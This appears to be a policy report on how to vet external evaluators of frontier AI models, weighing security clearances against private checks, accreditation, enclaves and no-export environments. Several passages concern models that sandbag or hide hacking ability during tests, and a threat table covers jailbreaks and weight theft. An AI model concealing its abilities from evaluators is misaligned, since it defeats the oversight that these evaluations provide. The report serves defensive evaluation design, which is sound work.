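Employees have a recent reason to be careful. TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers denied it. Any such leak would have begun with OpenAI's own staff, so vetting METR's people would not have stopped it. If the accusation is false, three people lost their jobs over contact with an evaluator that the company has since invited in.

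Either way, the case increases the value of clear rules about contact with assessors. An employee on an approved list at least knows that she can talk to an assessor without risking her job, while other employees have to guess whether they can.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, so the ordinary rules for government staff apply. In job advertisements, it has required the Baseline Personnel Security Standard and strongly preferred candidates who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check. Some posts require a higher level of clearance.

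A foreign specialist who had just arrived in London could therefore meet the minimum for many of the institute's jobs. A Counter-Terrorist Check would be harder to get because it usually requires three years of UK residence, but the institute only prefers it. These requirements are much lighter than those at the Huawei centre, where staff generally needed Developed Vetting.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, it asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. Under general federal rules, CAISI employees go through a background investigation but need a clearance only if their own tasks involve classified information. For unclassified tests of a company's model, the developer's terms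 matter more than clearance rules.

By contrast, anyone who sees the secret benchmark of hacking ability in the classified White House review would need a clearance. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the voluntary 30-day access scheme, also requires cybersecurity, nondisclosure and insider-threat protections for the models companies submit, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

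Those obligations require protecting the model but do not set a public rule on who may evaluate it. A White House official said the government had finished its unpublished framework on time. In August, five Democratic senators asked whether independent experts would take part at all.

As written, the order may leave little for outside evaluators to do. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal from the science policy group Federation of American Scientists, describes the assessment as an internal government process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The proposal argues that this leaves nobody outside the government with the expertise to catch its mistakes.

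The order also mentions "trusted partners", which are organisations, such as critical infrastructure companies, that may use a powerful model before its general release. They are not the model's evaluators. The order gives no public criteria for choosing them either, and the Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish some.

The group suggests using federally funded research centres as outside assessors to carry out the evaluation. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre that MITRE runs, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and suitable technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.

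This would avoid the long wait for new facility clearances and SCIFs, which matters when the whole test may last only 30 days. But it would add a step and give the work to organisations that depend on the government whose judgment they are supposed to check. A small nonprofit with foreign staff would still be excluded.

### What Europe asks of evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers that sign it are generally expected to use qualified, independent outside evaluators for their most capable models, unless they can show that a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any.

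The code has three main tests of whether an evaluator is qualified:

- It has expertise in the risk it is examining, and the technical skill and experience to evaluate models.
- It has suitable information security of its own.
- It has agreed to protect commercial secrets, if it needs to see them.

This screening resembles the accreditation of a commercial testing laboratory more than a security clearance, because it covers competence and confidentiality and ignores the evaluator's nationality. But no accreditation body certifies evaluators, so each developer has to judge for itself whether an evaluator's security is good enough. A nonprofit that satisfies one company may have to start again with the next.

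For insiders, the code separately calls for developers to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights of unreleased models. That rule would not cover an evaluator who only sends queries, but it might cover an embedded evaluator with white-box access, depending on the contract and on whether the developer's systems actually prevented the evaluator from reading or changing the weights.

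### Who uses which controls

The table compares the main arrangements. "By agreement" means that the terms depend on what the tester and the developer negotiate.

| Arrangement | Government clearance | Private or ordinary employment checks | Developer's premises | Developer's devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's normal work | Not part of its published policy | Background and reference checks by METR | No | No; METR's approved devices |
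| METR at Anthropic | None reported | METR's own hiring checks | Yes | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None in the published terms | OpenAI screens and approves each person | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Some posts; a Counter-Terrorist Check preferred for others | Baseline Personnel Security Standard | By agreement | By agreement |
| CAISI | For classified tasks | Federal background investigation | By agreement | By agreement |
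| White House classified review | Yes, to see the benchmark | Insider-risk protections; details not public | Not public | Not public |
| EU code of practice | No | Background checks for employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights | Not required | Not required |

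## What clearances would do to the pool of AI evaluators

Judging by the published terms, the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI were given access without government clearances. If a government or a developer required a clearance for access, some of them would have to stop, and there are already few evaluators.

### A small field with growing demand

METR has about 35 staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in August 2026 that she would like the team to be many times bigger and could raise the money, but could not find enough suitable people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. This comes from 金融界's Chinese-language report of the story, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of the 35 work directly on model evaluations.

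Other organisations are smaller still. AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, was trying to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year, so the average 197-day wait for a contractor's Secret clearance would cost about $250,000 for each person who had no other work in the meantime.

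Demand for evaluators is rising. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes an Illinois law, passed in July, that requires outside audits of whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. A Massachusetts bill would add independent assessments of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If such a law covered five developers and each assessment took six people eight weeks, the 15 assessments a year would take 720 person-weeks, or full-time work for about 16 people. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved.

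Figures on evaluators' citizenship are scarce, but the field recruits abroad. *METR is hiring*, an old job advertisement, offered US visa sponsorship for every listed role except research assistant. In AI research more broadly, about 37% of leading researchers at US institutions took their first degree in the United States and 38% in China, according to the think tank MacroPolo's analysis of papers accepted by a major 2022 conference. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since many immigrants later naturalise, but a citizens-only rule would exclude a large part of the field.

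### How many of the 30 would be left

The loss for an organisation depends on how many staff are eligible, how many of those will apply, how many the government approves, and how many it approves in time. The table estimates this loss for the invented nonprofit evaluator, which has 30 staff, 12 of them non-citizens, and eight weeks to examine an unreleased model. The estimate assumes that a government agency has classified the work and required everyone on it to hold a Secret clearance.

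| Step | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 30 | 30 | Invented example |
| US citizens | 18 | 18 | Invented example |
| Willing to apply | 9 | 16 | Guesses of 50% and 90% |
| Approved eventually | 8 | 16 | Approval rates of 90.8% and 98% |
| Approved within eight weeks | 0 | 2 | Guesses of 0% and 10% |

The share willing to apply is the estimate with the least evidence behind it. The Huawei centre in Banbury lost a "significant number" of potential recruits because of its clearance requirement, but its oversight board gave no percentage. An AI researcher might refuse because she doesn't want to list her relatives and past drug use on a government form, or ask permission for foreign holidays. Others might object to secret work on principle. Since evaluators can often find well-paid jobs that require none of this, a guess of 50% is not unreasonably low.

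The lower approval rate comes from the National Security Agency, which reported denying 9.2% of clearances in 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year*. The FBI reported denying 0.1%, but the government warned that agencies counted denials differently. The higher rate is the recent 98% figure for contractors, which includes people renewing a clearance.

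Denials matter very little. Even in the optimistic column, the nonprofit would lose only about one more person at the NSA's denial rate. It loses 12 people to the citizenship rule, and the two guesses about willingness differ by seven people.

With eight weeks to go, time is the biggest problem. Published averages do not show how many cases finish that quickly, so the 10% is a generous guess. The final row assumes that the nonprofit already has a facility clearance or that the agency hires the nonprofit's staff directly. Interim access might raise the total a little, but only for people with nothing worrying in their records.

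The waits are unlikely to shrink soon. The Pentagon's new computer system for background checks was supposed to be working by 2019, but the clearance agency paused the project in early 2024 after missing several milestones. The system will need another $2.2 billion through 2031, according to Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*.

If the nonprofit had a year's notice, it could expect between 8 and 16 cleared staff, or 27% to 53% of the organisation. These figures still understate the damage because skills are unevenly spread. Suppose only three of the 30 staff know how to build the probes that look for sandbagging, and each has the same 27% to 53% chance of getting a clearance. If their chances are independent, there is a 10% to 39% chance that none of the three gets one, which would leave the nonprofit with cleared staff who cannot do the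 work that needs white-box access.

If METR had the same mix of staff, it would keep about 9 to 19 of its 35 people. It already has six people at Anthropic and another assignment at OpenAI. A second team of six would bring the total to 12, more than the 9 people METR would keep under the pessimistic estimate.

### Academics and foreign organisations

A university laboratory would probably lose a larger share of its people than the nonprofit, because many of its doctoral students may be foreign. Foreign students can work on many sensitive subjects without a licence because US export rules exempt fundamental research that a university is free to publish. If the university accepts government control over publication, the research can lose that exemption. A professor who agreed to a restricted evaluation might therefore need export licences for her foreign students, even for the unclassified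 part of the work.

Only an organisation that exists under US law can hold a US facility clearance. A British evaluator could set up an American subsidiary, but it would be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) from the start. The United States also has security agreements with some allies, under which each government vets its own companies and people. Such an agreement could work for a British team on a joint government project, but it would not help a researcher from a country without one.

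Losing these groups would also make evaluations more alike. Software reviewers who use separate tools can catch errors that a shared tool would hide, and having several AI evaluation teams with different methods can help for a similar reason. If all the cleared evaluators came from two or three American contractors and used similar tests, a model that could fool one team might fool them all.

### Delays and gaps in published findings

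Developers already remove material from evaluators' reports. For classified work, the government would read the reports too, and it could object to different material. A company might remove a number that would help a competitor but leave in a description of a cyberattack that the government considered secret.

Clearances could also delay publication. An evaluator with access to sensitive compartmented information has to submit related writing for review, and the agency aims to reply within 30 working days. That is six weeks, while the invented nonprofit's whole project takes eight. If the company released the model two weeks after the evaluation ended, the public would have been using it for a month before the evaluator could publish a warning, even if the agency met its target.

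The duty would also apply to the evaluator's later work. Suppose she spends those eight weeks on classified cyber tests, then moves to a university. Three years later she writes a paper on an unrelated model, using a method that might derive from what she learned. She has to submit the paper for security review before showing it to an uncleared co-author. Most of what she writes would probably pass, but she might drop the subject to avoid the review, and nobody else would know which papers she had decided not to write.

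Evaluators have tried to protect themselves against hidden restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. A government that classifies the existence of a test would take away even that right, since the evaluator could not disclose the test, let alone explain its limits.

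If the government kept classified tests separate from ordinary evaluation, much of this burden would fall on only a few evaluators. A Secret clearance by itself brings no lifelong duty to submit writing for review. If the government instead required clearances for everyone and mixed the two kinds of work, nobody could be sure which findings they were free to publish.

### Withdrawing a critic's clearance

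A clearance depends on the government's continuing approval, and governments have withdrawn clearances from people whose views were unwelcome. The case closest to AI evaluation is that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. As a government adviser, he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in 1954, one day before it would have expired, citing his character and associations with communists. He never regained it, though in 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision and called the process flawed.

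Oppenheimer did have communist friends and relatives, and he had lied to security officers about an approach made to him on behalf of the Soviets, so his opponents could give a security reason for the decision. Almost anyone's file contains something an official could use the same way, particularly under a system that counts any doubt against the person.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, the former head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Krebs had publicly defended the security of the 2020 election, and the order accused him of censorship and of wrongly denying that the election was rigged. It also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. The company said fewer than ten of its staff had clearances. Krebs resigned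 a week later. An evaluation company that needed clearances for nearly all its work would be more exposed than SentinelOne, and could face strong pressure to drop an outspoken employee.

Both sides of American politics have made such complaints. In 2022 the FBI suspended the clearance of an employee, Marcus Allen, over doubts about his loyalty after the attack on the Capitol. Republicans in Congress said the bureau was punishing him for his opinions, and the bureau restored it in 2024.

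Courts offer limited protection against the denial or loss of a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and that nobody has a right to one. Judges have been more willing to hear constitutional claims. In 2025 they struck down orders against four law firms that included measures against the firms' clearances. That December, a judge blocked the revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for government whistleblowers. Zaid had by then been without it for about nine months, long enough for an evaluator to miss the entire eight-week project and probably the next few.

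Developers can also remove a critic. Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. But an evaluator who upsets Anthropic can still work with OpenAI, whereas if she lost her clearance, she would be shut out of every project that required one. The government's power is therefore more dangerous to her career, particularly if she criticised the government's own test.

### What clearances could add

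Clearances would do little to open up companies' secrets. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report under a private arrangement for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic later redacted METR's public report to keep information from rival developers, and a reader's clearance would not have changed that.

Companies might still show more to a cleared evaluator if the clearance reassured them, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outsiders a good deal of access without it. The best evidence for this effect would be a developer that refused an evaluator access and then granted it because the evaluator got a clearance. Without such a case, greater access is hard to treat as more than a possibility.

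The argument is much stronger for classified threats. Suppose a model generates a method for breaking into a power station's control system. An uncleared evaluator can check whether the method works on a test system. But if the answer is in secret intelligence, she can't check whether foreign hackers have used the method for years or would learn something new from it. A working method would be worrying, and one that taught hackers something new might be a reason to delay the model's release. A few cleared specialists could check whether it was new, though they might have to report their conclusion without the evidence.

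The government's own experience casts doubt on another argument supporters could make, that one clearance would replace separate checks by each developer. Federal agencies are supposed to accept one another's vetting decisions in most cases, but GAO found no reliable data on how often they do. Of 31 agencies that GAO surveyed in 2024, 22 said their most significant obstacle to accepting other agencies' decisions was incomplete or inaccurate information in computer systems. AI companies would have no duty to accept a government decision, and might reasonably want their own check for conflicts of interest.

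The time saved would be small. If each company took three weeks to screen an evaluator, she would have to work for ten companies before her total screening time exceeded the average 197 days for a Secret clearance.

Clearances could also bring in evaluators who already hold them. The government's continuous vetting system has about 984,000 contractor enrolments. If one person in a thousand had the right skills, there would be nearly a thousand possible evaluators, far more than METR employs. That rate is invented, and some of these people could not leave their current work. But national laboratories and defence contractors employ machine learning specialists, and some would be useful on nuclear or cyber tests. They would be less obviously suited to judging the government's conduct, because many of them depend on the government for their next contract.

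### Whether the pool would grow back

A new requirement might shrink the field at first and then attract people to it. A student is more likely to train as an evaluator if the law guarantees demand for evaluators, and an organisation with steady contracts can afford to wait for clearances. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that a bill she is writing with Representative Don Beyer includes a transition period, in which the government would do some of the work while independent organisations build capacity.

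Europe's experience with medical devices gives this argument some support. When stricter EU rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 inspection bodies had approval to certify devices under them. That number had grown to about 50 by 2025, but in the meantime the EU had to extend manufacturers' deadlines, partly because there were too few inspectors.

The inspection bodies had to prove their competence, but they could hire foreigners. The Huawei centre is a closer match because its staff needed a high-level clearance. It grew by only one person between the end of 2018 and the end of 2020. One centre with one client is weak evidence, and the trade restrictions on Huawei made those years unusual. Still, the centre grew this little even though it had money, a permanent building and the government's support.

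Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because some dangerous behaviour arises during training or when a company uses a model internally. If evaluators stay inside a company for years, a 28-week wait for a clearance becomes less of a problem. But long assignments also tie up more people, which makes it harder to replace those who can't get a clearance. Higher pay doesn't make people eligible if they aren't US citizens, and gaining citizenship takes time.

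### Independence from the company under review

The most serious doubts about today's evaluators concern their closeness to AI companies, and a clearance would do almost nothing to settle them.

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR disclosed its shared premises and the "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" that some of its staff have. Gyges thinks this understates the problem and compares METR with an accounting firm, where an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she or her boss had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. By that standard, Gyges writes, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

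Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR but admits having no proof.

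METR says that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain. Its public criticism of how Anthropic described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research is also evidence of independence, because a captured evaluator could easily have let the description pass. But the criticism was fairly gentle, and it cannot show what METR would do if it found something that threatened Anthropic's business or the jobs of METR employees' friends.

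The problem is wider than METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how the same people move between the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, AI companies and the foundations that pay for much of the work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the forum's standard for independence. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard is also lenient about family and friends, and it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also cannot remove evaluators' fear that they will lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report.

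A clearance investigation would uncover some of these facts, but they would mostly not affect the decision. Adjudicators use 13 guidelines to judge a person's loyalty to the United States, trustworthiness with secrets and vulnerability to pressure. One guideline covers conflicts caused by outside activities, but only conflicts with the duty to protect classified information, not with an evaluator's duty to judge a company fairly. The table compares the two kinds of check for an evaluator about to review a US company.

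| Fact about the evaluator | For a clearance | For a fair review of the company |
|---|---|---|
| She is not a US citizen | She is ineligible, with rare exceptions | Irrelevant |
| She has ignored large debts | Possible denial | Irrelevant, unless she owes the company money |
| Her brother works for a foreign defence ministry | Possible denial | Usually irrelevant |
| Her husband runs a team at the company | No concern by itself | She should not take part |
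| She owns shares in the company | No concern by itself | She should sell them or not take part |
| The company has just offered her a job | No concern by itself | She should decline it or not take part |

An evaluator could therefore get a Top Secret clearance even if her husband works for the company under review, which would make her a terrible choice to review it. A Canadian with no ties to the company might be very well suited to the work but unable to apply for a clearance.

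Evaluators have rules that come closer to what is needed. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Apollo accepts payment from the companies it evaluates, but not if the payment depends on the result. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Neither rule covers friendships, which are harder to define and much harder to police.

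Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would also shrink the pool. If a third of the hypothetical nonprofit's 8 to 16 cleared staff had close ties to the developer, only about 5 to 11 could take part. Excluding people for conflicts of interest at least makes the remaining team more credible, but the nonprofit would have fewer people to spare if its 12 non-citizens had already been excluded.

A clearance requirement might also push work towards evaluators with less financial independence. Large consulting firms can spread the cost of security staff and secure buildings over many government contracts, but a small nonprofit cannot. One such firm, Accenture, already evaluates Anthropic, which pays for the work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

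## Matching the vetting to the access in an AI evaluation

A developer that begins by asking who holds a clearance will probably vet some evaluators too much and others too little. Someone who only sends queries doesn't need the checks that would suit someone with a copy of the weights. A better procedure leaves vetting until last:

1. Name the claim under test and the evidence that would settle it.
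2. Find the least access that yields this evidence.
3. Ask what a dishonest or careless evaluator could take with that access.
4. Apply technical limits, then ask again what the evaluator could take.
5. Choose vetting that addresses whatever risk is left.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice break into a power station's control system. The evidence is a set of graded answers from a helpful-only version, so AL1 (queries only) is enough. If the developer instead claims that the model doesn't deliberately underperform on such tests, evaluators may need to read its activations, which requires AL3.

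Charnock and colleagues suggest a rough starting point for the second step. AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the results. The developer still has to check that the level provides the evidence needed for the particular claim.

For the third step, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) places threats on two scales: the attacker's resources and how far the threat depends on intent to harm. An API key accidentally posted online is at the bottom of both scales, and state espionage is at the top. A disgruntled contractor is low on resources but high on intent.

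Background checks mostly address intent. They might catch the contractor, but they would not stop someone from posting the key, because a careless person can have a spotless record. The procedure therefore puts technical limits before vetting.

### Controls for each threat

The RUSI taskforce matched controls to the threats it had identified. The table gives the main ones from Hurel and colleagues.

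| Threat | Technical limits | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves, no-export environments, watermarks on outputs | Personnel screening, session logs, limits on queries | Destruction of data after the work |
| Capability reconstruction | Access only to what the test requires | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | A ban on collecting answers to train an imitation |
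| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | Time-limited testing | Responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers that depend on clearance or the scope of the evaluation | Vetting of the outside party | Prompt reports of dangerous abilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Secure enclaves, software that blocks leaks | Security training | A duty to report incidents |
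| Credential compromise | Physical security keys, minimal permissions | Training, alerts for unusual activity | A security assessment of the evaluator before access begins |
| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | Checklists for ending access | A fixed end date |

The taskforce made developers responsible for every technical limit, for approving need-to-know, and for reviewing query patterns. Developers and evaluators share the other responsibilities.

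The taskforce lists vetting of people as a measure against only two of the seven threats, theft and weaponisation. Even for these, the access tiers depend on clearance *or* scope, so a developer could base them entirely on what each test requires. The taskforce also did not specify the kind of clearance, so a developer's own approval would fit the wording as well as a government's.

The controls have no separate entry for model manipulation, but isolated fine-tuning, which the taskforce lists under jailbreaks, would cover much of that risk.

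### Testing a model without being able to copy it

A no-export environment is a set of machines where evaluators can bring in their test code and run it beside the model, but can take out only the results that the developer's system lets through.

A daily limit on the size of the results released to an evaluator protects a model's weights well. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, which makes a terabyte of weights, and the limit is ten megabytes a day. An evaluator who disguised weights as results would need about 274 years to copy the model. In 40 working days she could take 0.04% of it. But the same limit does little to protect a training method that fits on one page.

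This arrangement also lets the developer watch everything the evaluator does, including her test questions. That matters because a company that can recognise a test can cheat on it, as Volkswagen did. Its software recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and let the cars pollute more on the road. An AI developer usually knows when a test is happening, so it wouldn't need to detect one.

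Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, define this conflict formally. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> are the equivalents in the other direction. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

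Activations could fall into the first overlap, because the evaluator needs them and the owner wants to protect them. Test questions could fall into the second if the owner wants to see every query to confirm that the evaluator is following the agreed rules.

Some developers offer not to keep records of queries, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

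A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer where the hardware encrypts data in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. A test works roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions and grade the answers.
2. The hardware loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed program.
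4. The developer sends encrypted weights and the evaluator sends encrypted questions, which only the enclave can unlock.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results, such as a score.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small early test with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The test used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says this model was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and acknowledges that the 2024 test used public data and fell short of a real double-blind evaluation.

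*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a 2026 trial of Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The trial ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. According to Google DeepMind (2026), both sides could verify cryptographically that their material stayed private. Google also supplied the cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust the enclave to keep Google out.

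### What enclaves cannot yet do

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small, fast model, but the largest models need many chips working together. *Attestable Audits* (2025) noted that enclaves on H100 chips did not yet support several chips at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gave a more optimistic assessment of connecting them and estimated that enclaves for evaluation were one to four years away. But it was unclear how well existing enclaves would withstand a determined attacker, and a solution might require new chips.

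The trial also used a benchmark, which is the easiest kind of test to automate. An evaluator looking for sandbagging needs to examine activations, change her probe and try again. Each extra result she takes out could reveal some of the developer's secrets. If the developer inspects her code to prevent this, it learns her method. Bucknall and colleagues criticised an earlier proposal because it required the model's owner to read and approve all the evaluator's code.

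Other methods have similar gaps. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement, such as that its model passed a test, without revealing the model, but the proposals Bucknall and colleagues examined still let the developer see the whole test. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that would reveal only the final result to each side.

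A trusted intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the intermediary would hold both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets, so it would need more careful vetting than either.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure infrastructure developers could use and what they have put in place. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that meet developers' security requirements, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. For now, an enclave is a good choice for running a private benchmark on a small model, while white-box work on a large model still requires a no-export environment and people the developer trusts.

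### Proposals for certified evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an evaluation of a company can justify. They are different from access levels AL1 to AL3. For example, AAL-1 can include log-probabilities, which belong to AL2.

| Level | Duration | Access | Who evaluates | What they could miss |
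|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries and some internal information | One organisation or a small team | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal documents and interviews | Accredited organisations | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas they did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several accredited organisations, with payment from someone other than the developer | Extremely sophisticated deception |
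| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access and short-notice inspections | Several accredited teams, probably with government involvement | Completely new methods of evasion |

Very uncertain estimates put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 with enough investment.

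Security clearances appear only at AAL-4, where evaluators may need national security information. That level could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. An American clearance would do little to reassure China, so the proposal suggests that the evaluation team may need members from several countries.

The independence rules are more demanding than the vetting rules. Lead evaluators could not directly own shares in the company under review, and everyone else would have to disclose theirs. From AAL-2 upwards, evaluators would also face cooling-off periods and limits on their reliance on any one client. Someone who had recently left an AI company could do a narrow technical task but not lead the evaluation, so that the rules would not exclude too many experts.

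Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, evaluation methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation by having qualified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited work, which would help newcomers gain experience.

An independent nonprofit, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would oversee the evaluators. The United States created that board to supervise financial auditors after the Enron scandal. A government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could inspect evaluators' work, fine them or revoke their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside both industries. These safeguards would matter because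 staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and all four organizations are likely candidates for accreditation.

Tlaie and Farrell instead propose that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, certify or accredit evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accreditation for a different reason. If evaluators keep their tests secret, the public can't judge the quality of the work, but an accreditation body could do so on the public's behalf.

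### Four ways to vet evaluators

The table compares four options. The shared industry credential is hypothetical, and its entries describe one way it could work. The funding arrangements shown for accreditation are also just one possibility.

| | Private background check | Shared industry credential | Accreditation of the organisation | Government clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who issues it** | The developer | A joint body of developers and evaluators | An accreditation body under independent oversight | A government agency |
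| **Who funds it** | The developer | Developers, through a common fund | Evaluators' fees, grants and a levy on developers | The government, though the organisation pays for its own security staff |
| **Who can revoke it** | The developer | The joint body | The accreditation body or its overseer | The government |
| **Protection** | Finds false CVs, some criminal records and conflicts of interest | Adds a record of breaches at other companies | Finds weak security and poor management | Looks harder at finances and foreign ties, and keeps checking |
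| **Delay** | Perhaps a few weeks for each client | A few weeks once, then very little | Months before the first job, then very little | An average of 197 days for a contractor's Secret clearance, plus the organisation's own |
| **People excluded** | Depends on criteria that may be private | Few, if the rules ignore nationality | No one directly, but small organisations may struggle with the cost | Almost all non-citizens, and people unwilling to apply |
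| **Independence** | Weak, because the developer can reject a critic | Better, if developers do not control the body | Strongest, if neither side controls the body | Independent of the developer but not of the government |

Private checks are the quickest way to start, but an evaluator with five clients may go through five separate checks, which a shared credential would avoid. OpenAI already runs a one-company version of such a credential for cybersecurity researchers, Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets people before giving them access to more permissive models.

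With a shared credential, as with a clearance, a single decision could shut an evaluator out of every project that requires it. The joint body would therefore need to publish its criteria, give written reasons for any refusal and allow appeals to a panel that developers don't control.

Accreditation deals best with the kinds of mistakes behind METR's incidents, because it covers how an organisation manages its servers and passwords. It does little to show whether a particular employee is honest, so an accredited evaluator could also run private checks on the few people who would see a model's internals. Only people who had to see classified information would then need clearances.

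### The invented evaluator's eight weeks

Suppose the developer claims that its unreleased model does not hide its hacking ability during tests, and the hypothetical nonprofit assigns six of its 30 staff to check the claim.

The evaluators need to read activations but don't need a copy of the weights. A dishonest member of the team could remember technical details, and a careless one could lose a password or leave notes on a train. The developer therefore provides locked-down laptops, logins that expire on the last day and a no-export environment in its office. On day 1, it also starts three-week background checks on the four people who will work there.

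| Working days | Task | Access | Place | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Agree on evidence and publication terms | None | Nonprofit's office | Conflict-of-interest declarations; the developer reviews the nonprofit's security |
| 4–12 | Put private hacking questions to the normal and helpful-only versions | AL1 | Nonprofit's office, on the developer's laptops | The nonprofit's own hiring checks |
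| 13–18 | Study log-probabilities and fine-tune a separate copy to bring out hidden ability | AL2 | Developer's servers, through the same laptops | The nonprofit's own hiring checks |
| 19–30 | Two people train probes on the activations | AL3, with no way to export the weights | Developer's office | The developer's background check |
| 31–34 | Two others repeat the main tests | AL3, with the same limits | Developer's office | The developer's background check |
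| 35–40 | Write the report, correct errors and settle redactions | Approved results only | Nonprofit's office | Nothing further |

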